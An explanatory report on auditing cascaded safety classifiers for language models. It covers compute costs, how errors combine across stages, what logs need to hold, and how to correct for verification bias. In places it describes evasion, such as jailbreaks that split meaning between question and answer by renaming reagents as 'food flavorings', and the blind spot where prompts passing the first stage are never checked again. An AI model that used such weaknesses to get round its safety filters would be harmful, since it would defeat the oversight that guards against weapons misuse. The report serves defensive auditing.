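# Auditing staged AI safety filters by re-examining their decisions

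## Staged safety filters and the re-examination of their decisions

A safety filter for a language model is a program that checks what users send to the model, what the model writes back, or both, and blocks material the operator has forbidden. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also train them to decline dangerous requests, but users find jailbreaks, ways of wording or disguising a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. The best-documented filters are meant to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and, more recently, with cyberattacks.

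Most of these filters are classifiers, models that take a piece of text and return a score for how likely it is to be harmful. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both arrange their classifiers in a cascade. The first stage uses little compute. It processes everything and passes the suspicious part to a slower, more accurate second stage. Passing a case to the next stage instead of deciding it is called escalation.

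Some of a cascade's decisions will be wrong, and the system's log cannot show which ones because it records only what the filter decided, not what it should have decided. An audit by re-examination looks for these errors by judging a sample of the decided cases again, more carefully than the filter could. What the audit has to examine depends on how the cascade works.

### Why the filters come in stages

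Filters are staged mainly to save computation. Anthropic's first published system of this kind, released in 2025, had no lightweight first stage. It added about 23% to the computation needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this overhead and refusal rate limited the system's use in practice. A later version caught jailbreaks better because it judged each answer together with the question behind it, but it used 50% more computation than Anthropic's own rebuild of the first system.

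In 2025 Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, wrote the cost of a two-stage filter as

cost per case = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ is the cost of running the first stage, C₂ the cost of running the second, and f the share of harmless cases that the first stage escalates. They left harmful cases out of the sum on the assumption that these are a negligible part of real traffic. Anthropic's first cascade gives some real numbers to put in. Its first-stage classifier cost about a third as much as its second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. With C₂ set at 1, the cost comes to 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the price of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that bill, so the obvious next step was to make the first stage almost free.

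A second classifier also adds delay, and people notice when an answer stalls. In a cascade, only the escalated cases take longer.

A first stage that can only escalate can also tolerate more false alarms than a single classifier that decides everything. Its false alarms use some computing and perhaps cause a short pause, whereas each false alarm from a single classifier is a refusal, so the operator has to set that classifier to flag very little. Anthropic therefore set the first stage of that early cascade to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal test collections, and relied on the second stage to clear the innocent cases flagged along with them.

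Cunningham, Peng and colleagues described a weakness in this arrangement. If an attacker gets a prompt past the weak model, the strong model never checks it.

### One exchange in Anthropic's cascade

The system that Anthropic described in January 2026 guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its first stage is a linear probe. When a language model produces a token (a word or a piece of one), it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies these by weights learned from labelled examples and adds up the results, so this stage doesn't require running a second model. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model, which needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

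Suppose a student asks Claude why certain insecticides kill insects, a subject that overlaps with the chemistry of nerve agents. As Claude answers, the probe scores each token, and a running average smooths the scores so that one odd word cannot flag the exchange. If the average stays below the threshold to the end, the first stage accepts the exchange and no other part of the cascade processes it.

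If the average crosses the threshold halfway through, the system escalates. The question and the answer so far go to the second stage, a classifier that Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It needs both halves because attackers have learned to split the meaning between them: some told the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which makes the answer look harmless on its own. The system then combines the two scores:

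final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores are logits, on which zero stands for even odds, positive numbers point towards harm and negative numbers away from it. Say the probe gives the student's exchange 1 and the classifier gives it −3. The final score is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.80, and with a cut-off at zero the answer carries on. With a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −1, the result is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.20, and the answer stops, even though the classifier alone would have let it through. (These scores and the cut-off are invented; the weights are Anthropic's.)

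Anthropic measured the system on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Out of a million exchanges, about 945,000 would be checked only by the probe, 55,000 would reach the second stage, and 500 would be blocked. If the first stage uses almost no compute and f is 0.055, the formula for compute per case gives about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier 0.43. This matches the eightfold reduction in the paper.

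The measurement was a shadow deployment, in which the operator runs a filter on live traffic and records its decisions without enforcing them. This helps an auditor because the exchange runs to its end unless another safeguard stops it. When a filter is enforced, a blocked answer breaks off in the middle, and a reviewer has to guess how it would have continued. Users also don't react to a block they never experience, so the traffic is much as it would have been without the new filter. For the same reason, a month of shadow traffic contains no attempts by attackers who have run into the new filter and are trying to get around it.

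The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries, harmful or not, that the system refused. Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls the same number a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Both descriptions can be right only if nearly all the refused queries were harmless, which would reflect badly on the filter. On the paper's definition, the system wrongly refused at most 0.05% of queries. The figure does not measure how many harmful queries got through.

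The summary also reports an 87% drop in refusals, measured against the original 2025 system's rate of 0.38%. In the paper's comparison of four systems, Anthropic's rebuild of that older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the earlier two-stage cascade refused 0.036%. The 0.05% rate is therefore about a third lower than the rebuild's but higher than the earlier cascade's.

### OpenAI's cascade, and the systems of 2026

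OpenAI took a different approach, described in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model, and ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, is a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run programs for the user. The filter's first stage is a fast classifier that only checks whether a text is about biology. If it is, the text goes to the second stage, a reasoning model, which sorts the response into a taxonomy of biological threats and so determines whether the user may see it. The taxonomy separates help with weaponization, high-risk "dual use" help (work that could serve a vaccine or a weapon) and general scientific explanation. OpenAI ran the filter on all of the agent's traffic, covering user messages, calls to outside tools and the final output.

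Anthropic's probe estimates harm, while OpenAI's first stage estimates subject matter, so they differ in what counts as a mistake. OpenAI's first stage is correct to send a pupil's question about cell division to the second stage. It errs when it takes a text about biology for something else, perhaps because the user disguised the topic. OpenAI published recall and precision for both stages, but measured them on test sets, not on live decisions.

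By September 2026, the first stage had grown to several topic classifiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Some of them read the model's activations, much as Anthropic's probe does, and a flag from any one classifier is enough to escalate. The cascade covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds another set of activation classifiers that look for signs that the model is about to produce something harmful. When one of these flags something, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check runs, then either resumes or blocks the answer.

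With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic changed how it handles flagged requests. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers them in Fable's place, and the user receives a notice. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that it set the classifiers cautiously, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can hold many queries and one flag is enough to count it. The Fable classifiers also cover a much wider range of requests: offensive cyber work, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers.

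Later figures are similarly hard to interpret. In July 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that users may now ask it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The security vendor NeuralTrust says the Opus 5 cyber filter again runs a probe on all traffic, backed by a language-model classifier, though a vendor's blog is weak evidence. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reported Anthropic's claim that the classifiers would trigger 85% less often, and also reported that their trigger rate on FrontierBench, a coding test, fell from 42% to 5%. A drop like that can come from a filter that tells harmful requests from harmless ones more reliably or from rules that forbid less, and the trigger rate alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

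In September 2026, Anthropic reported fewer false positives for Claude Fable 5.1 than Fable 5 had at launch. It defined false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Under that definition, blocking a harmless biology question is not a false positive if the company meant to block the whole subject. Anyone comparing error rates between systems, or between versions of one system, has to first check what each was supposed to block.

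### Counting the errors

An accepted case is an input, an output or a whole exchange that the system let through, at whichever stage. A rejected case is one that it blocked, or would have blocked if it had been enforcing its decisions. Fable's diverted requests count as rejected because the filter kept them from the model the user had chosen. The two possible errors are a miss, which is a harmful case that the system accepted (a false negative), and a wrongful rejection, which is a harmless case that it rejected (a false positive).

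The table shows how a million exchanges move through a cascade with the traffic shares of Anthropic's shadow deployment. The split between harmful and harmless exchanges is invented.

| Decision | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Accepted at stage two | 5 | 54,495 | 54,500 |
| Accepted at stage one | 15 | 944,985 | 945,000 |
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

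The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the system rejected, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of rejected cases that were harmful, here 80 out of 500, or 16%. Recall falls when the system lets harmful cases through, and precision falls when it rejects harmless ones.

A filter's precision depends partly on how common harmful exchanges are in the traffic. If the same filter receives ten times as many harmful exchanges, 1,000 in the million, and still catches 80% of them, it rejects 800 harmful exchanges along with roughly the same 420 harmless ones. Its precision rises from 16% to about 66%, even though the filter hasn't improved. A precision figure from a test set that is half attacks can therefore be badly wrong for ordinary traffic.

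Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is misleading here because it is higher with no filter at all. The cascade in the table makes 440 errors in a million decisions (420 wrongful rejections and 20 misses), so its accuracy is 99.956%. If the filter were switched off and every exchange accepted, the only errors would be the 100 harmful exchanges, and accuracy would rise to 99.99%. This happens because harm is so rare that accuracy depends almost entirely on the harmless exchanges.

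### What an audit by re-examination is

An operator can fill in the right-hand column of the table from its logs, which record how many cases it rejected and accepted at each stage. It does not know the values in the two middle columns, and every measure of error depends on them.

An audit by re-examination estimates those columns. The auditor samples both rejected and accepted cases so that every case has a known chance of selection. A reviewer then judges each sampled case afresh. The reviewer may be a specialist, a panel, or a slower and more capable model with more context, and should be better than the filter or at least independent of it. The audit treats the reviewer's judgment as the correct answer, called the reference label. The auditor then estimates the number of errors in the traffic as a whole from the sampled cases where the filter and the reviewer disagree and the known chances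 of selection.

Developers already do several things that resemble this. The closest is testing on a fixed benchmark, a set of cases with known answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both a benchmark test and a measurement from real use of how much its models flatter users. In the "offline" evaluation, on a fixed set of messages, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the previous model 0.145, where lower is better. The "online" measurement, on a random sample of responses to real users, found that flattery had become 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. Both showed improvement, but only the online one measured how often flattery occurs in use. For filters, the two kinds of measurement can differ widely because developers deliberately fill their test sets with hard cases. The set that OpenAI used for the Astra monitors mixed borderline cases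 from production traffic with conversations supplied by its investigators and synthetic examples of things it had not yet seen. Such a set is useful for finding weaknesses, but a score on it doesn't estimate the error rate among last week's conversations.

Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break the system, can prove that a certain kind of miss is possible and give some idea of the effort it takes, as Anthropic's 1,700 hours of attempts on its cascade did. It cannot show how many users have already succeeded.

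Live escalation resembles an audit in that the second stage judges some cases again, but it sees only those that the first stage sent up. In Anthropic's deployment, about 94.5% of traffic never reached the second stage. The second stage's verdict is also part of the decision being audited. Much of the human review that developers carry out is likewise limited to cases that already look suspicious to someone. OpenAI had specialists review agent conversations that might break its rules on biological threats, and had a team confirm and fix jailbreaks that came in from outside researchers, social media and its own monitoring. These reviews catch real misses, but they don't measure how many misses nobody suspected.

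User appeals uncover wrongful rejections, but only when the blocked user cares enough to complain. Misses go unreported because a user who got dangerous help has no reason to report it.

An audit should establish how many errors the system makes, which kind they are, and at which stage they happen. The total in the table is 440. The kind matters because a wrongful rejection may deny a student an answer about insecticides, while a miss may help somebody build a weapon, and a single error rate would count the two equally. All 420 wrongful rejections happened at stage two, because stage one cannot reject anything. Of the 20 misses, 15 happened at stage one. A better second-stage classifier would not catch those 15, because they would never reach it. The operator would have to lower the probe's threshold and pay for more escalation, or train a better probe.

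Even that attribution takes some work in Anthropic's design, because the probe's score still makes up more than half of the final score at stage two. In some of the five misses at that stage, the classifier may have scored the exchange as harmful, but a probe score only just above the probe's own threshold brought the final score below the stage-two threshold. An auditor can tell these cases from the classifier's own mistakes only if the operator has kept both scores for every escalated exchange.

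## How errors combine from one stage to the next

A cascade's overall error rate depends on the error rate of each stage, the rule that combines the stages' verdicts, and whether the stages tend to fail on the same cases.

### Confirmation, screening and weighted scores

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two routing rules in filters for models that take images as well as text. Under confirmation, the second stage checks only the cases the first stage flagged, and the system rejects a case only if both stages flag it. Under screening, the second stage checks only the cases the first stage did not flag, and the system rejects a case if either stage flags it.

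OpenAI's filter for ChatGPT agent works by confirmation, because the reasoning monitor can block only what the topic classifier has flagged as biology.

Screening gives the system a second chance to catch a harmful case, but it takes a lot of compute when most traffic is harmless. The probe in Anthropic's shadow deployment flagged about 5.5% of traffic, so under screening the compute-heavy second stage would have had to process the other 94.5%.

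The either-flag rule is more common where an operator puts one filter on the user's message and another on the model's response. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, compared this arrangement with a filter on the response alone. They used 1,250 human-labelled conversations, deliberately chosen to include a lot of harmful material, and a public set of 5,654 prompts. In both tests, users saw fewer harmful responses under the either-flag rule, but also fewer useful ones. Useful responses probably fell because the input filter blocked many alarming messages that the model would have answered safely.

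Anthropic's cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5 starts like confirmation but decides the escalated exchanges by the weighted sum of the two scores. With a cut-off at zero (an invented value, as before), the weights that Cunningham and colleagues published mean that the system rejects an escalated exchange when

classifier score > −1.22 × probe score

If the operator escalates exchanges even when their probe scores are negative, the system stops an exchange with a probe score of −1 only if the classifier scores it above 1.22.

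### The error formulas

Suppose that the stages err independently. This means that the harmful cases that stage one misses are no harder for stage two than other harmful cases, and that the harmless cases that set off stage one are no more likely than others to set off stage two. Write r₁ and r₂ for the recall of each stage when it runs alone on all the traffic. Write f₁ and f₂ for their false-positive rates, where a false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a stage flags. Then:

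confirmation: recall = r₁ × r₂; false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

screening: recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂); false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

The screening formula multiplies the miss rates because a harmful case now escapes only if both stages miss it.

In an invented example, the first stage has a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 5.5%, and the second has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 1%. Confirmation gives a combined recall of 0.765 and wrongly rejects 550 of every million harmless cases. Screening gives a combined recall of 0.985 but wrongly rejects about 64,000. With millions of users, a chatbot that used screening would refuse many harmless requests, which explains why an operator would accept the lower recall of confirmation.

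Nothing guarantees independence, though. The formulas that always hold use conditional shares:

confirmation: recall = r₁ × (share of the harmful cases flagged at stage one that stage two also flags)

screening: recall = r₁ + (1 − r₁) × (share of stage one's misses that stage two flags)

The false-positive rates follow the same pattern, with harmless cases in place of harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues note that these are identities, so they hold however the errors are related.

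The invented cascade in the previous section's table shows how errors combine. Stage one escalated 85 of the 100 harmful exchanges, and the system rejected 80 of those 85, so overall recall is 0.85 × 0.941 = 0.80. Stage one also escalated 5.49% of the harmless exchanges, and the system rejected 0.765% of those, so it rejected 0.042% of harmless exchanges overall. The 0.941 is the second stage's recall on the harmful exchanges it received, not on all harmful traffic. The log contains no second-stage verdict on the other 15.

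The second factor in the confirmation formula cannot exceed 1, so the system's recall cannot exceed r₁. In the invented cascade, a perfect second stage would raise recall only from 80% to 85%, because it still could not catch what the first stage missed.

Confirmation also limits false alarms, because the system cannot reject more harmless cases than the second stage would flag on its own. Cunningham and colleagues set the second stage of their earlier cascade to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, when it ran alone, so inside the cascade it could flag at most 0.1%. An operator can use this margin to lower the second threshold and catch more of the harmful cases that reach stage two.

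A weighted score loosens one of these limits. In a test on recorded jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade that averaged the probe's and the classifier's scores stopped more attacks than the classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the computation. Averaging makes this possible because a high probe score may outweigh a low classifier score, whereas a classifier that only confirms the probe's flags could not stop more attacks this way without a change to its threshold.

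### Likelihood ratios and precision

A second stage also changes how far an operator can trust a rejection. The size of the change depends on the stage's likelihood ratio, which is its recall divided by its false-positive rate. Multiplying the odds that a case is harmful by this ratio gives the odds that a flagged case is harmful.

In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) apply this to automated security testing, where a scorer decides whether each simulated attack on a language model succeeded. The arithmetic is the same as for a filter. They assume that 5% of attacks succeed and that a crude scorer has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Out of 1,000 attempts, it correctly flags 45 of the 50 successes but also flags 285 of the 950 failures, so its precision is 0.14.

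A judge then checks only the flagged attempts, with a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. Its likelihood ratio is 8.5, and if the scorer and judge err independently, their ratios multiply to 25.5. About 38 real successes and 28 or 29 false alarms remain, so precision rises to 0.57, but the judge discards about seven real successes that the scorer had found.

These calculations use assumed rates, and the results depend heavily on the assumption that the scorer and the judge make errors independently. If the judge saw all 950 failures, a false-positive rate of 0.1 would produce 95 false alarms. Under independence, these are spread evenly, so only 28 or 29 fall among the 285 failed attempts that the scorer had already flagged. But if the same features trigger false alarms in both, such as a polite refusal that repeats the dangerous phrase, all 95 could fall among those 285. Precision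 would then be 38 out of 133, or 0.29, about half the value calculated under independence, even though the judge's recall and overall false-positive rate are unchanged. A judge that always repeated the scorer's verdict would add no information, because its likelihood ratio would be 1 on the cases it received.

### What OpenAI's test figures can and cannot tell

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737 for the topic classifier, and a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 for the reasoning monitor. Multiplying the two recalls gives 0.804, but this may not be the recall of the two stages combined.

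If the two stages' errors are not independent, their recalls determine only a range for the system's recall. For example, out of 1,000 dangerous texts, the topic classifier might miss 40 and the monitor, if it received them all, might miss 162. If no text is in both groups, the system misses 202 and its recall is 0.798. If the monitor would also have missed all 40, the system misses only 162 and its recall is 0.838. The range is narrow because the topic classifier misses so few texts. Two stages with a recall of 0.8 each could give a system recall anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

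So dependence hardly matters for this pair of numbers. The real trouble is that they don't describe the same 1,000 texts.

OpenAI tested the topic classifier on material that resembled production traffic, with synthetic labels for biology and everything else, and chose a threshold that gave a recall of at least 0.95. This figure measures recall on all biology texts, most of which are harmless. Out of a million biology texts, a classifier with a recall of 0.960 misses 40,000. If 1,000 of the million are dangerous, the missed texts could include all of them or none, and the published figure would be the same. Someone who wants help with a pathogen has a reason to disguise the subject that a student revising for an exam doesn't, so recall on dangerous texts could be well below 0.960.

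OpenAI made the monitor's test deliberately hard by filling it with jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and with borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. Biology experts labeled each example. A test set selected for earlier failures probably understates how well the monitor handles ordinary attempts. It also gives little indication of how the monitor would handle attacks that nobody has invented yet.

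Therefore, neither 0.804 nor the range around it measures the system's recall on traffic. The units also differ, because the filter checks each conversation at several points and may get several chances to stop a dangerous one.

The precisions are even less portable. Multiplying them means nothing, since the first counts biology texts among flagged texts and the second counts dangerous texts among flagged biology. Turning the monitor's precision into a false-positive rate requires h, the share of its test set that was dangerous:

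false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × h / (1 − h)

OpenAI did not publish h. The monitor flagged about 46% of the harmless cases in the set if half the set was dangerous, or about 5% if a tenth was. Even the right value would apply to borderline biology questions, not ordinary ones. Such rates can differ greatly between datasets. Zhang and colleagues set a threshold to give 5% false positives on one benchmark, and it gave as much as 79.5% on another.

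A similar multiplication applies to the filter and the model's own training to refuse, if the two fail independently. On challenging prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the model answered safely 87.9% of the time without the filter. If the filter misses 19.6% of the other 12.1%, about 2.4% of the prompts get through both. The true figure may well be higher, because a prompt disguised well enough to defeat the model's training may also defeat the filter.

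### Evidence on shared failures

There is little published evidence on whether stages fail together. The best comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who scored about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming with the probe and with two text classifiers of different sizes. The two text classifiers ranked the exchanges more similarly than the probe and the Haiku-based classifier did. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, when every system was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

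A plausible mechanism is that the probe uses the activations of the model generating the answer, whereas the other classifiers use only the text.

A rank correlation over jailbreak attempts measures shared errors only indirectly. Two good classifiers will rank many attempts alike because both are right about them. A cascade's recall depends on how often stage two would flag the harmful exchanges that stage one misses. Anthropic also chose the weight for each combination on the same data it used for the comparison. This inflates the combinations' measured performance, though probably not by much for the probe, since equal weights did nearly as well.

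The stages also share training data. The probe was trained on about a quarter of the exchanges in the text classifiers' training data, with labels from another of Anthropic's classifiers. If that data contained no examples of some kind of attack, both stages are likely to be weak against it.

Noumi and colleagues describe a cheaper design, which uses the same model for both stages with different instructions, as "one detector with extra latency". They recommend making the second stage meaningfully different, for example by using a model from another provider, another kind of evidence, or a fixed rule that checks something the first model cannot fake. They base this advice on the arithmetic and did not test it on a live filter. The same argument applies to an audit, because its reviewer may share the filter's blind spots.

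Hu and colleagues describe a related weakness in systems that rewrite a flagged response instead of blocking it. Their system runs the rewritten text through the same filter before showing it. This second check ensures that the new text passes the filter, but the text could still be unsafe, especially since the researchers had tuned the rewriting instructions against that filter.

### When a report mixes two routing rules

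A cascade's costs and detections have to be counted under the same rule. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier implementation did not do this. It counted the second stage's cost only for cases the first stage had flagged, as in confirmation, but counted a detection whenever either stage flagged a case, as in screening. No real system could produce that pair of figures, since the second stage cannot catch a case it never processes. The implementation also calculated the second stage's catch rate from the first stage's counts alone, in a way that could give a negative number.

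The researchers then measured each rule. Their first stage was a linear probe, and their second was another pass through the same model with a safety prompt. The table shows the results on two public benchmarks for SmolVLM2, the smaller of their two models.

| Benchmark | Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSCBench | Probe alone | 34.9% | 2.4% | 0.226 ms |
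| VSCBench | Confirmation | 4.2% | 0.0% | 44.2 ms |
| VSCBench | Screening | 20.6% | 3.6% | 202.9 ms |
| VSCBench | Second stage alone | 10.1% | 5.4% | 223.4 ms |
| MSSBench | Probe alone | 40.3% | 6.7% | 0.226 ms |
| MSSBench | Confirmation | 16.9% | 0.0% | 62.5 ms |
| MSSBench | Screening | 23.4% | 1.1% | 201.7 ms |
| MSSBench | Second stage alone | 26.0% | 3.3% | 223.4 ms |

On VSCBench, the old mistake would have paired the screening stage's recall of 20.6% with the confirmation stage's time of 44.2 milliseconds, making the cascade look more than four times faster than it was.

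Screening's recall is lower than the probe's because its thresholds are stricter. Zhang and colleagues held every system to 5% false positives on the data they used to set thresholds, so two stages sharing that allowance must each be stricter than they would be alone. This is consistent with the formulas, since a second chance to flag a case cannot remove a detection if the first stage's threshold stays the same. Confirmation used almost none of its allowance, so looser thresholds might have recovered some of its recall. The probe was also the better detector here, so adding a weaker second stage was unlikely to help much.

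In an older version of the experiment, a cascade came out ahead in one of four settings, which used the larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Screening reached a recall of 92.3% against the probe's 88.0%, while sending 58.1% of requests to the second stage. But in that version the same photograph could appear in both the training and the test data. Once the researchers stopped photographs from appearing in both, the probe's recall in that setting fell to 29.9%.

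### What the log must contain

To trace an error to a stage, an auditor first has to establish which stages processed the exchange and which one made the final decision. A harmful exchange that the first stage never escalated is a stage-one miss. Under screening, a miss means that both stages failed, and a wrongful rejection is the fault of whichever stage flagged the exchange. Under confirmation, both stages flag every wrongly rejected exchange, but a topic classifier that correctly escalated a harmless biology question is not at fault.

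The log must also record every stage's score and the threshold then in force, plus the weights if the system combines scores. For example, with Anthropic's weights and a cut-off at zero, a probe score of −1 outweighs a classifier score of 1, so a harmful exchange gets through. An auditor who has only the total, −0.10, would blame the classifier. If any of several first-stage classifiers can trigger escalation, as in OpenAI's filter for GPT-6 Astra, the log must include each one's score.

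A case that stopped at stage one has no stage-two score, but the auditor can run stage two on it afterwards. If stage two flags the case, a lower threshold at stage one would have helped. If not, both stages miss it, and more escalation would have cost money without catching it. The auditor should use the version of stage two that was in service that day. The auditor should also use the text as it stood when stage one made its decision, because a filter that runs while the model is writing may receive only part of the answer.

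Hu and colleagues recorded several of their models under the provider's general name, which can point to a different model later, and did not fix the exact revisions of others. Anyone who wants to replay their results exactly has to rely on the saved outputs and labels. Noumi and colleagues recommend a procedure that begins by storing the prompt, the response, the model identifiers, the settings and a content hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the text).

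Their procedure also keeps a separate outcome for cases that a stage could not score because of an error, a blocked call or an exhausted budget. Many testing tools record these cases as negatives. In a filter, a crash would then be recorded as finding nothing wrong. OpenAI reports that both its stages are more than 99.9% reliable. If that is the share of cases each stage processed successfully, up to 1,000 in a million could pass a stage without a verdict, twice as many as Anthropic's shadow deployment flagged.

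Finally, each score has to stay attached to the right exchange. One of Zhang and colleagues' programs filed model states under the wrong sample identifiers, and they noticed only because a second program gave different values for the same samples. The same bug in a filter's log would attach one user's score to another user's conversation. The records would still look complete, and the auditor would blame the wrong stage.

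## Why accepted and rejected cases must both be sampled

Reviewers' time is expensive, and nearly every case that a filter accepts is harmless. An operator may therefore want to audit only the rejections. The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

1. Harmful cases are far more common among rejected cases than among accepted ones.
2. Reviewers should spend their time where harmful cases are common.
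3. Reviewers who check every rejected case learn how often the filter was right.
4. So checking the rejected cases is enough to know how well the filter works.

Reviewing only rejected cases shows how often a filter was right when it rejected something, which is its precision. It doesn't show the filter's recall, because every harmful case the filter misses is among the accepted ones. Suppose a filter handles 100,000 cases, 100 of them harmful, and rejects 500, of which 80 are harmful. Its precision is 16% and its recall is 80%. If the accepted cases contained 2,000 harmful ones instead of 20, reviewers who saw only the rejections would still report 16% precision, but recall would be under 4%. Concentrating on rejections does make sense for a team that wants to find and ban dangerous users, since harmful cases make up 16% of rejected cases and only about 0.02% of accepted ones.

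Operators of social media platforms face the same problem, because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that this should mean precision and recall. They calculate recall by dividing the violations a platform acted on by its estimated total of violations. That total is the number of posts times the base rate, which in the example is 100,000 × 0.1%, or 100, so recall is 80 divided by 100, or 80%. Wei and colleagues count every takedown as a violation acted on, which works only if wrongful takedowns are rare. In the example, counting all 500 takedowns would give a recall of 500%. The operator also needs to look at accepted cases to estimate the base rate.

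### A worked example of verification bias

Suppose the operator agrees to check some accepted cases too. Reviewers judge all 500 rejections and a random 1% of the 99,500 accepted cases.

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 500 | 99,500 |
| Harmful cases | 80 | 20 |
| Cases checked | 500 | 995 |
| Harmful cases expected among those checked | 80 | 0.2 |
| Weight of each checked case | 1 | 100 |
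| Harmful cases after weighting | 80 | 20 |

If the operator pools everything the reviewers checked, the expected counts give a recall of 80 / 80.2, or about 99.8%. This is far too high because the reviewers checked every correct rejection but only one in a hundred of the misses. Each checked acceptance stands for 100 accepted cases, so it should count 100 times. The 0.2 then becomes 20, and recall is 80 / 100, the true 80%.

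Pooling also makes the filter look much worse on harmless cases. The reviewers find 420 harmless cases among the rejections and about 995 among the acceptances, so the filter appears to reject 30% of harmless cases when it actually rejects 0.42%. An operator who believed the pooled numbers might loosen the filter, even though it already lets through a fifth of the harmful cases.

Statisticians call it verification bias when the chance of re-examining a case depends on the filter's decision and the analysis ignores this. It is an old problem in medicine, where doctors tend to send only patients who test positive for a more definitive examination. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias that the investigators had not recognised. Reid, Lachs and Feinstein found verification bias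 in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain it in medical terms. For a filter, it becomes

recall = (R × r) / (R × r + A × a)

where R is the number of rejected cases, r the share of checked rejections that are harmful, A the number of accepted cases, and a the share of checked acceptances that are harmful. With the expected counts from the example, R × r is 500 × 80/500 = 80 and A × a is 99,500 × 0.2/995 = 20. Recall is again 80%.

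Arifin and Yusof apply the formula to 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. The scan was positive for 1,423 of them. Doctors checked 427 of these patients with coronary angiography, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, and found disease in 195. They checked only 44 of the 1,265 patients with a negative scan and found disease in five. Among all the checked patients, the scan has a recall of 97.5% and a false-positive rate of 85.6%. The correction lowers the recall to 81.9% and the false-positive rate to 40.8%. Precision stays at 45.7%, because it depends only on the patients with a positive scan.

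*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that even precision estimates become biased when other information about the patient, not just the test result, helps determine who gets the further examination. If a filter's reviewers check only the rejections that look most alarming, they will overestimate its precision.

The correction similarly requires that, within the accepted cases and within the rejected ones, harmful cases are as likely to be checked as harmless ones. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, therefore recommend checking a random share of the people who test negative. In their prostate cancer study, 221 of 403 men tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one of the 221 had a biopsy, and he had it because a computer system found something suspicious on his scan. The formula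 would apply his result to the other 220 men, so it would estimate that either none or all of them have significant cancer.

The condition fails for a filter if staff pick out accepted cases that look odd. If they are twice as likely to pick a harmful case as a harmless one, the formula gives about 40 misses instead of 20, and a recall of 67%. If the harmful cases are well disguised and only half as likely to be picked, it gives about 10 misses and a recall of 89%. Arifin and Yusof describe an extension by Zhou that reports a range of this kind when nobody knows how selective the checking was. Another method they describe lets the chance of a check depend on the disease, and it estimates the heart scan's recall at 71.2% instead of 81.9%. Both estimates use the same records but make different assumptions about the unchecked patients.

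Misses that users report are a selective sample in the same way, so *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) uses them only to set a minimum for the number of misses.

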